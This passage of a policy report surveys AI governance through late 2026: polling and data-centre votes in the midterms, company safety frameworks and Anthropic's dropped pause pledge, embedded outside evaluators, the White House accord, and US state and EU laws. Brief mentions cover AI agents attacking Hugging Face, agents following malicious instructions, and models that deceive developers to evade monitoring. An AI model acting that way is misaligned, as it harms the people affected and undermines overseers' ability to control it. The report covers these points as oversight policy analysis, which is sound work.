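These polls show little about what people would give up for safety. Respondents can prefer safety to "innovation" without giving up anything, whereas real limits on AI could mean higher prices, slower medical progress or lower returns on pension savings. Researchers can study such trade-offs with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of policies whose features vary at random. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used this method for climate agreements in 2013. They found that support fell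 as the cost to households rose, and was higher for agreements that included more countries and a small penalty for missing targets. A similar experiment on AI could vary the regulator, the inspectors' powers, China's participation and the monthly cost. Until someone runs one, the large majorities for safety are poor evidence that the public would back any particular institution.

### The November 2026 elections

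The American midterm elections tested opinion on a more concrete issue, the data centres that run AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% a "major" factor. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same combined 56% as the share who cited "AI and data centers". The difference matters because a voter could worry about AI without minding a data centre nearby, or the reverse.

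The headline figure is also easy to exaggerate. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centres a "top issue", but voters could name any number of major factors. Roughly nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. In a June poll that made respondents "choose just one" answer for "the biggest issue facing the country today", only 1% chose AI, against 29% for the cost of living, according to Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). AI may have mattered more by November, but a politician who ignored it probably risked fewer votes than the headlines implied.

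Opposition to data centres crossed party lines. In the exit poll, 76% of voters opposed building one in their community. By one count, voters in ten states backed 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. But the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to planning rules.

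Most opponents of data centers gave reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

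The votes are nevertheless some evidence that people will give something up, since earlier polling had found that more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Campaigners for limits on AI may find allies among these voters, but the alliance could be fragile. A developer that moved its data centre to another state, or powered it cleanly and paid its neighbours' bills, would satisfy many local opponents without making its models any safer.

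### Simulation exercises

Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, lets people practise making decisions about AI in a crisis or under pressure from a rival. Polls cannot show what decision-makers would do in those situations. Teams act as governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research investments as AI advances over several simulated years, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years.

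Races between teams were repeatedly destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. This fits the theoretical work on races and the case for verification, because players seem to find it easier to agree on restraint than to trust that it will last.

The games are weak evidence that real governments would behave this way. Their designers decided how fast AI advances and how dangerous it becomes, and running 43 games with similar rules cannot correct a mistaken assumption in those rules. One of the designers' stated aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and players who have just heard about that risk may cooperate more readily than ministers facing an election. The published lessons also come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators,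 who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones.

Exercises are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. RAND has applied its "Day After" method, which dates from the 1990s, to advanced AI. Players face a crisis, then return to the present to decide what they should have prepared. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and a second followed that September. The agency used the lessons in a January 2025 guide on how companies and officials can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. An exercise can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, and organisers can run it again to check whether the problem has been fixed.

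## What AI companies promised and what they did

Experts and voters both assign AI developers much of the responsibility for safety. Since 2023, developers have accepted some of it in promises to governments and in their own policies. Companies faced no penalty for breaking most of these promises, so their record of keeping them is a fair test of what they do for safety when the law does not force them.

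### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. A typical framework works like this:

1. The company names a capability threshold, such as a model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
2. Its staff, sometimes with outside testers, check whether a new model has reached the threshold or is close to it.
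3. If so, the company must apply specified safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

Anthropic's policy led it to release Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for biological weapons. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop some employees who already had access to systems that handle the model. Companies can make such changes shortly before a rule applies because they write the rules themselves.

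Executives usually make the final decision on release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises OpenAI for letting its leadership override the internal Safety Advisory Group. According to the index, it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to release decisions.

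### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing, security, watermarks and research on social risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which staff can reach a model's weights. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

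The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes are consistent only with 17%.) They averaged 34% on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

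A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose what they did. High scores can also mislead. Watermarking averaged 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. The study has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The first signatories scored 69%, against 45% for the September 2023 group, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments already suited the way the first signatories worked.

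At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks published by late 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not said how much risk they would accept or what capabilities would make them pause development.

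That study graded the quality of companies' documents, but a company can behave better or worse than its document says. Conduct sometimes becomes public in other ways. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

### The AI Safety Index

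The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, grades companies about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition it gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published the average grades.

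The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. It gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The highest grade for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling much more powerful systems, was a D+.

These grades depend more on judgement than the White House scores do. The institute keeps individual reviewers' marks confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, which favours companies that publish a lot, but the reviewers could also consider conduct that contradicts a written policy. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

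The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

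Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In its place, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, publish a list of safety goals, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It now promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in the AI race and also thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

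Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because rivals would carry on, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone. Anthropic also said that test results were often too ambiguous to persuade others of a danger, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company probably could not meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

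Critics replied that the old pledge was meant for this situation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the industry of a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore its commitment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which still provides for safeguards and, in some circumstances, delay. Chris Painter of METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, instead saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

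Anthropic's reasoning is hard to refute for a single company, and withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper with no intention of honouring it. But if every company reasons this way and none believes it has a clear lead, a promise that binds only the leader will restrain none of them, however dangerous their models become. The Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks could not be controlled made no exception for companies with competitors.

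### Who can overrule the chief executive

Some developers have tried to build restraint into their legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept control when it set up a profit-making arm in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

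A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their authority in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal and that product safety had not been the reason for it. The dismissal was therefore an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. It still showed that formal authority gives a board little control when staff and funding can move to another company. A board that tried to halt a profitable model would face the same threat.

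Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's main business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A trust whose members own no shares in it can choose most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules.

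Public benefit corporation status does little by itself to hold a company to its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, so people the company endangers cannot. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Selling shares will bring in more owners with a financial interest in rapid development.

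### The commitments of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps to pace AI development: placing outside evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the second would need the American government to exempt competitors from antitrust law so that they could discuss limits. The article also pointed out that letting others check Anthropic's work is different from slowing down.

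Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could talk to staff directly. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Altman called this a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same".

Evaluators have a good technical reason to work inside a company. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors the models its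 own staff use. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning applies to any evaluator.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four layers of control:

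- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by having an outsider help check each company's controls, but it does not require the outsider to publish anything. Its last layer relies on directors who can stand up to management, which OpenAI's directors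 could not do for long in 2023.

### What the evaluators have received

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Company | Arrangement | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with office space and access close to that of the company's own risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
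| METR | OpenAI | Two separate assessments | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with defined limits on access | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | On site for six weeks | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers working at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training |

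METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require it to remove material in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

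These terms followed hard bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, among other conditions.

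OpenAI's evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data when an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access, so readers can judge what its report leaves out. The projects are short and have set topics, though OpenAI calls this a first phase and says longer arrangements will follow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the arrangement plausibly satisfied the White House accord, but not Altman's promise to match Anthropic.

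Anthropic has delivered most of what Amodei promised, and OpenAI has delivered part of what Altman promised. Both companies have given outside evaluators access, but it is still untested whether evaluators can publish something seriously damaging to a company and keep that access.

### Does competition wear promises down?

Voluntary action can be fast. METR was working inside Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's essay, more than a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. Developers also know their own systems better than any legislator, and they can try a practice before a law makes it mandatory. Companies invented and tested safety frameworks before California and the EU required them.

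Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible for visible practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk report, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

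Companies have mostly kept promises to test models and publish documents, but the leading developers have weakened their promise to stop, the one that could make them lose their position. Economic models of AI races predict this pattern. Legal pressure may also explain some of the good behaviour, since the Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

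Companies can still comply with a law only on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California and kept another for its real decisions, and he doubts that any rule could stop a determined company from gaming a risk report. But a legal duty would at least bind the rivals whose behaviour Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge. Amodei now wants legislation that covers risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Even the signatories of the White House accord allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

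## Laws in force and laws proposed

Legislators first tried to turn company promises into legal duties in California, where most leading American developers are headquartered. The governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, and its defeat influenced the laws that followed in other states.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as versions fine-tuned for more than $10 million. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage to infrastructure. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance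 every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

Supporters, including Bengio and Hinton, regarded these duties as modest. Leading companies had already promised to test their models, and ordinary negligence law already requires businesses to take reasonable care. Opponents included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and OpenAI. They argued that nobody could say what reasonable care meant for a technology this new, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Ng preferred laws against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the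 Senate by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public false confidence because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. The new law changed a developer's main duty from preventing harm to publishing how it intends to do so. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits.

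New York similarly weakened its bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version she signed in March 2026 omits that prohibition and closely follows California's text.

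### The state laws and the EU AI Act

The table compares the three American state laws with the EU's rules for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. The California and New York columns follow the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois reporting deadlines come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the penalties come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

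| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Large frontier developers, also defined by revenue | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Similar to California's, plus audits | Evaluate models; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure |
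| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside auditor | Not required | Not required | Every year | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
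| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers August 2026 |

California and New York also require frontier developers with less revenue to publish basic information about each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses of both laws cover only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must therefore report a critical incident, but would face no fine under either law for failing to do so.

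The EU Act states its duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Signatories must assess four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; powerful cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and go ahead only if the model stays within it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

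California passed two further laws on auditing in September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one, but a careful developer has some reason to, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though a good audit does not settle the case.

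California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Illinois's compulsory audits will begin a year before California's register has to open.

### Following one developer through the rules

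Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It intends to release the model in the United States and Europe in the spring of 2028, when all the duties in the table will apply.

**Before training.** The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the EU threshold. In New York, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement listing its owners and contact details. The statement only identifies the company. No American state reviews the training plan or decides whether the run may go ahead.

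The company must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it will use, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of using models internally. It chooses its own thresholds, but breaking the published framework violates state law. The company can still change the framework. In California and New York, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, would therefore be acting lawfully if it explained why.

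**Assessing the model.** The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model, and the summary must say how far outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets or information that would endanger security if published, but must keep the full version for five years. It must also send California and New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

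**Independent audits and evaluations.** Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance. An auditor could confirm that the developer had run every test in its framework even if the tests were poor. In Europe, the Code also calls for independent evaluation of the model itself, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

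**Reporting incidents.** If thieves copy the model's weights but nobody has yet been hurt, the Code requires the company to tell the EU's AI Office within five days. California and New York count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so the company would not normally have to report it there. By the time somebody was hurt, the copies might be impossible to recover.

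If an AI model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, California and New York require a report only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes the initial judgement about whether the risk meets that threshold. California requires the developer to report within 15 days of discovering the incident, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred.

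**Protecting whistleblowers.** California protects a safety engineer who believes an AI model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe and tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no law. If the engineer is dismissed and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The company must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month and, in most cases, pass the reports to its directors every quarter.

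SB 53 gives these protections only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-centre technician who discovered such a risk would have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report a breach of the law. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety. Illinois has created its own protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

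California and New York do not forbid a company to release a model, even if the assessment shows that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The release would break their laws only if the company had promised in its framework to withhold such a model or had misled the public about the danger. The European Commission, however, can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

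The penalties differ just as much. The American fine of $1 million is 0.05% of this company's annual revenue, while the European maximum is $60 million. If a month's delay would cost the company $50 million in sales, the American fine alone would not make it wait. California's legislature declared that it wanted more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", which SB 53 does not itself require.

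### Enforcement so far

The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois do not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's law has applied since the start of 2026, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI itself treated the coding model as high-risk in cybersecurity. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was complying with the law. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies' own documents enforceable, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but had no right to sue under SB 53.

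Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the reporting duty works, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's emergency office must produce annual summaries from January 2027, but these will combine the reports and omit names. The attorney general must publish similar summaries of whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due a year later. A summary that lists no incidents might only mean that developers did not notice their failures or that the law defines incidents too narrowly.

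The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, so its first months with these powers are weak evidence of how strict it will be.

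### Government evaluators and access to models

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate companies. Their governments created both without legal power to demand models, so they have depended on agreements with developers. In 2025 Google told *TIME* magazine that it had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release. Testing at that stage could still find faults but could not influence the decision to release.

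Voluntary access has some advantages. Developers may share more with technical staff who cannot fine them, and the institutes were able to start work without waiting for legislation. The institutes also don't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 CAISI tested several such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

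The developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse access to an unreleased model. Only the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel a provider of a general-purpose model to let it examine the model, including its source code. The office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. These powers are of little use unless the office can recruit people with the skills to exercise them.

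### China's pre-release checks

China already requires something closer to prior approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. Under the technical standard used for these checks, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

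China has the administrative system to license AI, but these checks deal mainly with political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing rather than catastrophic risks. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, including the internal systems that worry many researchers most. A 2025 framework from a Chinese standards committee discusses loss of control, but it is not legally binding.

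### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Many technology companies want Congress to replace the states' AI laws with one national standard. The Senate rejected the bluntest form of preemption on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration must persuade judges that each law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.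 In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No American state law in the table contains such a power. The secretary would need early evidence from inside the company to use it well, so whether government evaluators can demand access matters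 here too.

In return, Section 9(b) of the original bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this to floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its yearly audits, and another state could require audits every six months. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

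Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues that companies need consistent rules in all 50 states. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

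Conflicting rules are a problem in some areas. Schruers gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the information they can use to do so. The argument about conflicting rules is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties, and none imposes its full requirements on small businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that together they have created a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate across the country.

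Supporters of state authority argue that Congress has been too slow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that legislators can try different approaches in different states. He plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also objects to a three-year preemption provision in what it calls the proposed Frontier AI Act, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

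Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control of matters such as fraud and deepfakes. There is a good case for this division, because an engineered pathogen would spread beyond Utah and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories needed to assess it. The main objection to full preemption is that if Congress displaced state laws with a weak standard, it would remove the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk and might take years to replace them. Floor preemption avoids that danger by letting states add to the federal standard, though companies could then face 50 different sets of additions.

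Under SB 53, California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. New York can do the same, but would still require copies of the reports. SB 53 also preempts any city or county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of the 120th Congress, which meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build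 their successors with little human involvement.

Even with these majorities, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to pass the bill, because most legislation needs 60 votes there to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, up to 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, up to 11 more. By moving to floor preemption, Trahan may win over Democrats who want to protect their states' laws, but she gives up the provision that Republicans and the industry wanted most.

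Stricter bills face even longer odds:

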